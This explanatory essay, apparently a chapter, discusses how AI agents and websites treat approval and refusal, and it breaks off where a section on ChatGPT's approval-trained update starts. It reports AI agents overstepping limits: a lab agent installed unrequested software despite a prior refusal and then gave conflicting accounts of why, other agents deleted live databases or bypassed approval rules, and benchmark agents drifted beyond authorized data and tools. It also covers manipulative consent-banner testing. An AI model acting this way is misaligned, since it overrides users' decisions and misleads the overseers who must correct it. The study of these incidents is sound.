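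The prompts need testing too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, using one of four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe requests. They approved 32.5 per cent when the prompt also gave the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. When the same information was organised around the combined consequence of the agent's actions, they approved 24.2 per cent, although this further drop could be due to chance.

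The reorganised prompt also had drawbacks. The median decision took 33 seconds, about twice as long as with the short prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Each version had only 20 volunteers, and the analysis was exploratory. Still, repeating the user's original instructions is a promising change to try in Yan's experiment, where overreach meant going beyond what the user had asked for.

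The timing of prompts could also vary. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. But preferring these checks doesn't mean people would use them well. Yan's rule-writers felt in control while approving two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

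## Agents that stretch one approval to cover later actions

In Yan's experiment, people approved most of the overreach the assistant carried out. An agent can also overreach without approval, by treating an earlier request or a vague reply as permission for something new. Because no prompt appears, the user may not find out until the work is done.

### "Continue" at a Cincinnati laboratory

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes such a case at a University of Cincinnati lab that studies the spread of disease. The lab used six AI agents. The main one, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run commands on the lab's system without approval. Another, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work.

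The head of the lab showed both agents a software tool for developers. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had looked into the tool's security or shown that the lab needed it, and the head agreed not to install it. The reviewing agent then messaged the main agent, telling it not to proceed, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded an enthusiastic article about the same tool for discussion, then asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent offered three. It said the lab's setup was brittle, which was true, since several parts had failed that day. It then presented the tool as the solution and praised the lab's feedback loop. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in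 the same turn. Whenever a step failed, it tried another that needed wider access. The head noticed and told it to stop about twelve minutes after forwarding the article.

By then the agent had installed 107 components that nobody had asked for and overwritten the lab's register of its own 17. The reviewing agent found and removed one unauthorized program the next day but missed the rest of the damage, which a fuller check revealed two days later.

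### Why the refusal did not last

The refusal existed only as a message. No setting blocked the installation, and the lab had no policy on installing software. The agent's written instructions were to ask first about anything it was uncertain of, but also to be resourceful before asking, and they gave neither priority. The model received the order to stand down as ordinary text, alongside a newer article with many reasons to install the tool.

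A refusal has to last longer than an approval to be effective. Approval to install a tool needs to work only once, because the tool then stays installed, but a refusal has to hold every time the subject comes up. If there is a 5 per cent chance each time that the agent takes some remark as consent, the chance that the refusal still holds after *n* occasions is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half at the fourteenth. An agent that forgets an approval usually just has to ask again.

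Software can store an approval or a refusal. Android saves repeated refusals, while Claude Code's prompt for a shell command lets the user save an approval but not a refusal. An agent that relies on its conversation history has stored neither in a form it must follow.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2025 incident that shows the same weakness. A coding agent from the firm Replit deleted a company's live database after the company's founder had told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent treats a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request to weigh against others.

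Cuadros and Maiga conclude that systems should enforce earlier refusals as rules. In Cincinnati, a block on installing software would have stopped the agent at its first command. The lab's first remedy was to add a "zero tolerance" section on system changes to the agent's configuration file. Such a section is more prominent than a message, but the model can still misjudge it unless something else enforces it.

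Enforcing refusals has a drawback too, since a refusal can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The head had only deferred the tool, and a good article might have been a reason to reconsider. An agent can ask again without overriding the refusal, with a question like "You decided against this tool earlier today. Should I install it now?"

### How the agent gave "continue" a second meaning

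"Continue" normally means "give me more" after a list of observations, but after a proposal it can mean "go ahead". The agent made the head's reply ambiguous by working a recommendation into the insights the head had asked for. It had also tied the tool to real faults, so agreeing that the lab had a problem could look like agreeing to the remedy.

The head never saw a yes-or-no question. Because the agent announced the approval and acted on it in the same turn, the head could not correct the misunderstanding before the installation began.

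The agent later gave two different explanations. It told the reviewing agent that the installation had not finished because a component was missing. When the head questioned it, the agent instead described a mistake of judgement. It said that the article had seemed to solve a problem it was already working on, and that it had wanted only a go-ahead. The second explanation fits the logs better, but Cuadros and Maiga treat it as text shaped by the head's questions, not as a record of what happened inside the model.

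Cuadros and Maiga also don't claim that the article caused the installation. The agent was already inclined to install the tool before the article arrived, its instructions conflicted, and nothing restricted which commands it could run. Language models also sometimes fail to follow conflicting instructions when no new content has influenced them. They propose the term "ambient persuasion" for cases where ordinary content, not written to manipulate an agent, precedes an unauthorized action. They list six persuasive features of the article, including a famous company's name and the promise of easy installation, but concede that most technology announcements share them.

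The agent's earlier run of about two weeks without a comparable incident is weak evidence that the article made the difference, because 14 uneventful days are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a daily risk of up to about 19 per cent. Part of the account also comes from Cuadros, who built and operated the system. To isolate the cause, researchers could run many copies of the agent, with and without the article, and with the refusal stored either as a message or as a rule. They could also replace "continue" with "tell me more".

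Nobody seems to have steered the head towards approval. The article was written for human developers, and the head shared it only for discussion. The early answer didn't determine the outcome either, since it was a no.

### Testing agents with tempting shortcuts

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured overreach in simulated workplaces, where they could repeat the same situation many times. They define authorization drift as an agent going beyond what it may do while pursuing the user's goal, without anyone instructing it to. The limits come from the task, the simulated workplace's policies and ordinary professional norms. The study therefore tests whether agents stretch the permission implied by the user's request, not how they treat an explicit earlier approval.

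In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and gives it the contact details it needs. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The table lists the four kinds of drift with an example of each. The example for data comes from the study, and the other three extend it. The last column shows how often each kind occurred in runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One run can contain several kinds.

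| Kind of drift | What the agent exceeds | In the email task | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The information it may use | Reads the manager's mailbox | 45% |
| Tool | The tools it may use | Sends the email with a tool meant for someone else | 14% |
| Scope | The goal the user set | Also rewrites the customer's record | 13% |
| Time | The period the task should last | Keeps contacting the customer after finishing the draft | 15% |

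The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. The agent's permitted tools return details that make an unauthorized next step look useful, but the details include no instruction to take it. The article in Cincinnati may have worked in a similar way. A program compared the agent's actions with a list of unauthorized ones, and an AI model judged whether the agent had completed the task, regardless of any unauthorized steps.

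Cao and colleagues tested 13 models, six of which appear below.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

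The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most. Ministral completed fewer tasks than Claude or the Qwen models but did best at completing them within the limits. Llama-4-Maverick almost never drifted, but it also did little of the work, so it had few chances to overreach.

Most of the drift was avoidable. For 86 per cent of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one model finished the work without drifting. However, some tasks may have been unfair, because a person who checked 20 of the tasks found a workable permitted route in only 14.

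These rates come from tasks chosen to tempt agents, so they don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. The researchers kept a task only if two trial models took an unauthorized step in at least two of eight runs. One of those trial models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate, which the selection probably inflated. All 13 models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

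### The same tasks, again and again

When Cao and colleagues ran the benchmark four times, the standard deviation of each model's drift rate was below two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results suggest that drift also tended to recur in the same tasks. The model drifted in 57.1 per cent of runs. If every task had carried that same risk in each run, about 97 per cent of tasks would have produced drift at least once in four runs (1 − 0.429⁴). Only 66 per cent did, and those tasks produced drift in about 86 per cent of their runs.

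So drift depended heavily on the task. A developer who tests an agent several times on the same job can learn where it tends to overreach and add a check there. Rerunning the job would seldom improve the agent's behaviour.

When agents drift also affects where checks should go. Agents mostly gathered too much data in the first half of a task, and expanded its scope or carried on too long in the second half. A single approval at the start would come before all of this. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting how much an agent may collect early on and checking later whether it has already finished what the user asked for.

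### Permissions that outlive their purpose

A single-session benchmark cannot show what happens to a permission over weeks or months. Wang and colleagues examined this using 695 reported incidents from two public databases, which they sorted into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. One kind, "overextension of delegated authority", appeared in 44 incidents. In this kind of failure, a permission or decision that a user gave for one purpose gradually extends to broader activities.

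In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug using an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon had granted those rights for the engineer's own work, but the agent used them to carry out a decision the engineer had not made.

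Agents can also stretch permission to read data. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored copies of content from more than 20,000 code repositories after the owners had made the repositories private or deleted them.

Wang and colleagues classify many more incidents, 261, as "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. The Cincinnati case fits this category better because nobody had ever approved the installation. An incident can belong to more than one category.

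Boundary violations made up about 38 per cent of incidents both when a person took part at each step and when the agent led the work. Overextended authority was more common when the agent led, appearing in 28 of 242 incidents (11.6 per cent), compared with 16 of 453 when a person took part at each step (3.5 per cent). One would expect a difference in this direction, since an agent that works alone can carry its permissions from one task into the next.

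But these are shares of publicly reported failures, which depend on what journalists and users notice, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences. In a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 incidents in all.

### What developers' rules say an approval covers

AI companies publish rules on how their models should treat permission. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the worked examples in the revised Spec.

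| What the user has said | What the model may do | When it must stop or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a business trip costing up to $4,000, with 24 hours to arrange it | Book within those limits | Before exceeding either limit, even if that would benefit the user |
| Pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking | Pay them | If the supplier's bank details change |
| Get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means | Argue the user's case honestly | If only a lie would work, it must admit failure and ask whether to pay |
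| Don't let me order sweets on impulse | Order cupcakes for a child's class without asking | If the user asks for a chocolate cake, it checks first |

The invoice example comes closest to showing when an approval lapses. An invoice for $3,000 with new bank details meets the user's stated condition, but the user assumed the money would go to the same supplier, and a change of account is a common sign of fraud. The approval therefore covers only payments that fit its purpose, whereas a saved command rule in Claude Code applies to any command that matches the rule's text.

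In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi explains that in the sweets example, a later request for cake does not cancel the earlier instruction. The model has to check unless the user explicitly overrides that instruction. By the same reasoning, a vague "continue" would not have cancelled the order to stand down. Thezvi would also let users set rules for themselves in advance that take real effort to override.

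Two other passages thezvi describes bear on the Cincinnati case. A model may consider what a user would probably decide on reflection, but should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has made. It also should not get around a prohibition indirectly or by delegating the forbidden action to another agent.

The revision lets users explicitly override the principle that models should control and report side effects, the unrequested consequences of a model's actions. Previously, only OpenAI could change that principle. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the principle now includes clearer guidance on authorization.

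Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on specific rules, but its guidance on approvals is fairly definite. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against other information. According to the constitution, a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

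In Cincinnati, an agent relayed a refusal rather than an approval. There is good reason to require less proof of a refusal, because wrongly obeying one usually causes only delay, while wrongly acting on an approval can destroy data.

All these rules leave the model to decide whether circumstances have changed enough to ask again. Thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. Suppose a supplier's bank details stay the same, but its usual $300 invoice rises to $4,900. The user's limit permits the payment, but the examples do not show whether the model should make it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully follow the revised Spec. Neither company's rules applied to the agent that installed the tool, because it ran on a Google model.

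### The cost of asking about everything

An agent could avoid nearly all of these mistakes by asking before every step, but few people would want to use it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while taking care over real-world effects. Under the revised Spec, the model should not ask about the cupcakes or ask a restaurant owner to repeat restaurant names from earlier conversations.

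A rough calculation shows when an agent should ask the user. Suppose answering takes the user one minute and undoing an unwanted installation takes three hours. If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the installation is unwanted exceeds 1 in 180, or about 0.6 per cent. For an action that takes two minutes to undo, it should ask only if the chance exceeds 50 per cent.

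But users do not always give the right answer. Anthropic's testers caught 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 prompts. If users caught unwanted installations at the same rates, the threshold for asking would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 3 per cent early in a session and about 11 per cent after 50 prompts. Each unnecessary question may therefore make the necessary ones less useful. When an action could do permanent damage and users are likely to miss it, an enforced limit protects them better than another prompt.

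Making an agent more restrained can also stop it from finishing its task. Cao and colleagues tested a setup in which the agent plans its steps before carrying them out. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, drift fell from 61 to 8 per cent of runs, but the share of runs that completed the task without drifting also fell, from 37 to about 21 per cent. A low drift rate is therefore a poor target on its own. The planning setup did not make the agent ask more questions, so these results don't show how asking affects completion. But if an agent stopped to ask, the benchmark would record no drift and probably no finished task either.

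Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between approving every step and handing over the whole task. In the business trip example, the user agrees to a budget and a deadline, which replaces a series of prompts with one approval that has explicit limits. For minor choices, the model can act on an assumption and show it to the user. In an example from Infobae, the model compares job offers using a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, and tells the user so that they can correct it. This works because the user can ask for another comparison. If an agent installed software based on an assumption, telling the user afterward would be too late for them to prevent it.

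## Consent banners chosen by how many people accept

In Cincinnati, an agent treated one person's vague reply as permission. A website can use thousands of visitors' answers to its consent banner to decide how it asks everyone who comes later.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a shopping basket or a login working, while others let advertisers track a person across sites. EU law requires a website to get consent before it stores any cookie that the service does not strictly need. Websites usually ask for consent in a banner, and those that sell targeted advertising earn more when visitors accept.

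### How a test picks the winner

Suppose a website's software shows each new visitor one of two versions of its consent banner at random until 10,000 people have seen each version. Sixty per cent accept version A and 63 per cent accept version B. Because the software assigned banners at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so the gap comes from either the design or luck.

The team checks whether chance could explain the three-point gap by comparing it with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With an overall acceptance rate of 0.615, the standard error is √(0.615 × 0.385 × 2/10,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. The gap is about 4.4 times as large (z ≈ 4.4). If people were equally likely to accept either banner, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one test in 50,000. The website keeps B and drops A.

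The team then tests B against a new version, and so on. If each of ten rounds gains two points, acceptance rises from 60 to 80 per cent. With 10,000 visitors per version, each gain would be statistically significant (z between 2.9 and 3.5). One round might enlarge the "accept" button, another shorten the text, and another move "reject" to a settings page. The resulting banner can mislead visitors without anyone deciding to mislead them, because the team only compares two percentages each time and keeps the banner with the higher one.

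By the end, 20 more of every 100 visitors agree to tracking. As in the urn model, a yes counts the same whether the request became clearer or refusing became harder.

This is selection by approval with very little path dependence. A banner with a true advantage of three points would lose a test of this size less than once in 100,000 tries. The greedy rule, by contrast, could permanently discard the better framing after two answers. The outcome still depends on which versions the team tries, and small tests are less reliable. If a team tried ten equally good banners on 1,000 visitors each, the highest-scoring one would typically score about 2.4 points above its true rate.

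Which banner wins also depends on how the team defines acceptance. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study in which 68 per cent of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4 per cent accepted all cookies and 5.3 per cent rejected them all. The acceptance rate was therefore 25 per cent among all users, but 83 per cent among those who accepted or rejected everything. A team that counts all visitors will tend to keep banners that are hard to ignore, while a team that counts only the people who answered has more to gain from making refusal difficult.

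### What experiments on banners found

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested how banner design affects consent among 82,890 visitors to a German-language shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. Most visitors had no reason to think they were in a study when they answered.

The first experiment varied the banner's position. In the bottom left corner, 37.1 per cent of visitors clicked on it, compared with 2.9 per cent for a bar across the top. The corner banner probably covered text that people wanted to read. In every position more people accepted than declined, so a website that measures acceptances per visitor could raise that rate by putting its banner in the way. Utz and colleagues kept the corner position for their later experiments, much as a commercial team would, although they had chosen it for the total number of responses, not just acceptances.

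The second experiment compared nine banners on about 36,000 people. Some banners highlighted the "accept" button or ticked boxes in advance. In a third experiment, with about 32,000 people, changing the wording and the link to the privacy policy made little difference.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller but more detailed study, in which 40 participants in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited. Each participant saw each of eight designs four times. The table gives the main results of both studies.

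| Change to the banner | Whose answers | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight "accept" when it is the only choice | Utz and colleagues, mobile visitors | From 39.2% to 50.8% |
| Highlight "accept" when it is the only choice | Utz and colleagues, desktop visitors | From 21.1% to 26.9% |
| Tick every category in advance | Utz and colleagues, visitors who made a choice | From 0.16% to 83.55% |
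| Remove "reject all" from the first page | Nouwens and colleagues, 40 participants | Up 22 to 23 points |
| Add detailed choices to the first page | Nouwens and colleagues, 40 participants | Down 8 to 20 points |

Pre-ticked boxes had by far the largest effect, but they do not seem to have persuaded anyone. Nearly as many people responded to the banner with empty boxes (1,239) as to the one with ticked boxes (1,380). Most submitted the form unchanged, and only two of the 1,239 ticked everything themselves. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a banner said they did so because it annoyed them. Few visitors took the survey, but this answer fits the behaviour of people who want to dismiss a banner and do not much care about its content.

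Utz and colleagues checked this result against about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent banners to other websites. They found the same pattern, with acceptance at 5.6 per cent when the boxes were empty and 98.8 per cent when they were already ticked. This was not an experiment, because the 2,000 websites in the records had chosen their own settings.

The result for removing "reject all" is less precise. The 40 participants, many of them students, came from a university mailing list and a researcher's personal contacts, and the pop-ups appeared on every fourth page. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because 93 per cent of interactions never went beyond the first page, so most people never saw an option to refuse on the second.

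*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) objects to judging designs by acceptance rates at all, because people may agree out of habit and study participants may share data more freely when they trust the researchers to protect it. The second reason applies to the 40 volunteers but hardly to the shop's visitors. Random assignment spreads habitual clickers evenly across the versions, so habit alone cannot create a gap between them. But habit may be why a design works, since someone who always clicks the brightest button will give a different answer if the website changes which button is brightest.

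Testing can also favour the fairer design. In the shop experiment, more visitors accepted when the banner offered both "accept" and "decline" than when it offered only a plain "accept" link. A team choosing between the two by how many people accepted would have kept the version that let people refuse.

### Built to mislead, kept by a test, or copied

Dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people against their own interests, are common in consent banners. Utz and colleagues found that 57.4 per cent of 1,000 banners collected in August 2018 steered people. *Senseful Consense* cites a study of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86 per cent of those with a "reject" option used visual emphasis to encourage acceptance. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes an inspection that found dark patterns in 297 of 300 news sites' banners.

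These surveys recorded only the finished banners, so they cannot show whether a designer put a bright "accept" button beside a grey "reject" link to prevent refusals or whether that design happened to do better in a test.

The website's owner may also have copied the banner. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular UK websites that used banner software from five suppliers. Only 11.8 per cent met three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. The share was 26.2 per cent for one supplier, QuantCast, and zero for another, Crownpeak. These differences suggest that the software mattered a good deal, but the researchers could not tell whether site owners had chosen the bad settings, suppliers had encouraged them, or the software was old. An owner who keeps a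 supplier's settings has not tested them and may not have intended their effect.

There is some evidence for each of the other two routes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues write in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that people generally craft deceptive designs by hand to exploit users' biases. Companies also measure acceptance closely. QuantCast has advertised a consent rate above 90 per cent, and suppliers sell tools for testing one banner against another. None of this shows what share of misleading banners came from testing.

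If a team plans to test only banners that make refusing harder, the plan itself shows that the team wants to discourage refusals. If the plan also includes banners that make refusing easier, and checks whether visitors understood the question, a winning banner that misleads visitors is more likely to be an accident. But if the team learns that the banner wins because visitors cannot find "reject", and keeps it for its acceptance rate, the team is now misleading them knowingly.

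### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

If a test selects a misleading banner and nobody notices why it works, it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated the visitors. Philosophers give at least three answers.

On the traditional view, manipulation requires intent. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses. The best argument for requiring intent is that people constantly affect one another in ways that bypass reason. In an example from *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, another person triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. That person has influenced Daniel without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

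Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, accepts that the standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. Since nobody can identify one in many cases of algorithmic influence, Graff concludes that those cases are not manipulation and looks for another explanation of what is wrong with them. On this approach, the team that tested the banner would not have manipulated visitors but could still have wronged them.

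The team intended to raise acceptance but not to mislead anyone, and it is hard to say which intention counts. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's middle position that it is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. A team that never asks why its banner works could well meet that condition.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, drops the requirement that a manipulator intend to mislead. On this view, someone manipulates another person if they aim to get that person to do something and don't care whether their method shows the person any reasons for doing it. Klenk first called this carelessness, then renamed it indifference because manipulators can plan with great care.

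Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, a father who opposes his daughter's trip to New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. Defining manipulation as hidden influence would also imply that a salesman's flattery stops being manipulative once the car buyer sees through it. Klenk thinks that whether an action is manipulative should depend on the person doing it.

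*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and who would lie if lies worked better. This example is the strongest support for the indifference view because it locates the fault in how the politician chooses a method, even when the method happens to be a good one.

A banner chosen purely for its acceptance rate clearly meets Klenk's definition of manipulation. But so does a banner with two equal buttons and a clear explanation, if the team kept it only because it scored highest. It seems odd to say that visitors to the second banner encountered manipulation when they had everything they needed to choose freely. Klenk can reply that the definition is about the action, not its effect on the other person, and that manipulation is not always wrong. Even so, a definition that covers both banners does little to help visitors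 tell which one to worry about. Klenk admits that the view may prove too broad for AI systems and still needs a way to measure whether a method reveals reasons.

A third approach uses selection for an effect as a substitute for intent. Carroll and colleagues want to separate systems that influence people by accident from those that do so systematically. They treat a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One definition they discuss, from criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

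A website's repeated tests come close to meeting all four. There were other banners, the software counts acceptances, past results predict future ones, and acceptance is the score. The best argument for this approach is that if hiding "reject" had lowered acceptance, the process would have dropped that feature. The feature is therefore there because of its effect, just as it would be if a designer had wanted the effect. Klenk's later version similarly allows that a subscription that is hard to cancel can have the function of locking people in even if nobody intended it. This approach also gives the right answer about Daniel, because no process had selected the other person's behaviour for its effect on him.

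The weak point is that the test selected banners for acceptance, not confusion. If people accepted because they liked the new wording, the hidden "reject" button may have had no effect. Showing the same visitors a second screen with two plain buttons could test this. If most of the extra acceptances disappeared, the likely explanation would be that people had accepted because refusing was difficult.

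The table applies the three views to three banners.

| Banner | Intent to mislead is necessary | Indifference is enough | Selection can replace intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer hides "reject" to prevent refusals | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| A test keeps a banner that hides "reject" | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative if hiding it produced the extra yeses |
| A test keeps a clear banner with equal buttons | Not manipulative | Manipulative if only acceptance counted | Not manipulative |

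The last column fits the banners best, provided that manipulation also involves something hidden or misleading, since otherwise every popular design would count. Deliberate manipulation means that someone chose a framing in order to mislead. Selected manipulation means that a misleading framing stayed in use because misleading people led more of them to accept, whether or not anyone knew. Selection by approval means only the process of keeping the framings that more people accept, which can include honest ones.

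Carroll and colleagues add that describing a system as having intent does not excuse its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe. A website team is responsible in the same way, because it chose the score, supplied the banner versions and could have checked what visitors understood.

### Purpose and effect in EU law

Under EU law, whether consent is valid mostly does not depend on intent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, took effect in May 2018 and defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Nouwens and colleagues explain that, for banners, this means continuing to browse does not count as consent, pre-ticked boxes are invalid, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The UK regulator's guidance also treated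 a banner that emphasises "agree" over "reject" as non-compliant.

These conditions concern the quality of the visitor's consent, so a website cannot defend an invalid banner by explaining that it chose the banner through testing. The website must also be able to show that it had valid consent, and its own test records could count against it. If acceptance rises by 20 percentage points when "reject" moves to another page, the website will struggle to argue that all the additional people who accepted did so freely.

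The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, deals with manipulation more directly. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law's preamble covers practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect", which would include manipulation that arises because a company picks the banner most people accept. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, the law partly reflects research on consent banners.

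However, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's consumer law on unfair commercial practices already covers, so cookie consent remains largely a matter for the GDPR. The article also covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and not ordinary news sites or shops. Most small platforms are exempt.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but "effect" does not seem to.

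The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 lean towards judging a system by its effect rather than by intent. They interpret the ban as covering a system that manipulates people even if no human meant it to, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before legislators had settled the Act's text, suggests that intent, as Carroll and colleagues define it, would separate systems that manipulate people systematically from those that do so by chance.

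The AI Act will seldom apply to cookie banners. A simple comparison of two percentages is probably not an AI system under the Act's definition, and accepting cookies rarely causes significant harm on its own. The Act's ban is more relevant to a system that writes a different request for each person and learns from the answers.

Carroll and colleagues note that the law on market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Rules based on effect spare regulators from proving what a company intended, which is especially hard when software made the choice. But a website owner can break such rules unknowingly. Concrete requirements make this less likely, because an owner can check whether two buttons are equally easy to reach.

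### Asking again after a refusal

A website can also raise acceptance without changing its banner, by asking repeatedly. Nouwens and colleagues describe how banner software looks for a stored answer in the visitor's browser and asks again if it finds none or treats the old one as expired. If refusals expire sooner than acceptances, the software asks people who refused more often, and acceptances accumulate as some of them change their answer.

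If a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of accepting each request, regardless of earlier answers, and is asked once a month, the chance of accepting at least once in a year is 72 per cent (1 − 0.9¹²). The next table shows how waiting periods would change that figure, assuming the website asks at the start and again as soon as each waiting period ends.

| Wait after a refusal | Requests in a year | Chance of at least one yes |
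|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | 72% |
| Three months | 4 | 34% |
| Four months | 3 | 27% |
| Six months | 2 | 19% |

These waiting periods are still being negotiated. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would make websites wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. *What to Know About the European Commission's Digital Omnibus Package*, by the consent software vendor Usercentrics, reports that the Council shortened the wait to four months and would require websites to let people refuse with a single click. Germany wanted three months, with exceptions, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the news site netzpolitik.org.

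Under the Council's text, consent would still last longer than a refusal. According to Playtech's *UE vrea să elimine o parte dintre mesajele enervante*, a website could not repeat a request while an earlier consent remained valid, but it could ask again four months after a refusal. In the example above, the chance of at least one acceptance would reach 79 per cent after five years (15 requests). Android is stricter with apps and stops showing a permission prompt after two refusals.

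The wait would also apply only to requests from the same provider for the same purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's version, says it is unclear how regulators will interpret "the same purpose" for services with several functions. A website might divide advertising into narrower purposes and ask about each in turn. Visitors who clear their cookies may also erase the record of their refusal.

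The Commission also made a more ambitious proposal, under which people would set their preference once, in the browser, and all websites except those of media companies would have to respect it. The Council dropped this plan. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, reports that governments feared news publishers would lose advertising income, and that Google had warned them of a collapse in revenue. Kollnig, who has worked on such browser signals, replies that online advertising survived the spread of a similar signal in the United States, where twelve states now require websites to honour it. The comparison is imperfect because the American signal only stops companies from selling or sharing data, and does not refuse all tracking.

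If people set their consent choices in the browser, websites would not control the wording and timing of the request, so they would have less to optimise by testing banners. The browser's default would matter more, since many people would never change it.

None of these rules is in force. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and talks with the Council cannot start until it does. Members have submitted 1,840 amendments, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, and the lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027. Under the Council's text, the cookie rules would apply 24 months after adoption, so even a law passed in spring 2027 would not limit repeated requests until spring 2029.

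## The ChatGPT update trained on users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' ratings, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become too eager to please. Training on ratings directly changes how a chatbot writes, so nobody has to write the different versions first, as a website must when it tests which consent banner visitors favour.

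### How a rating becomes a reward

To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a language model to predict text. The developer then trains it to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and after that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal.

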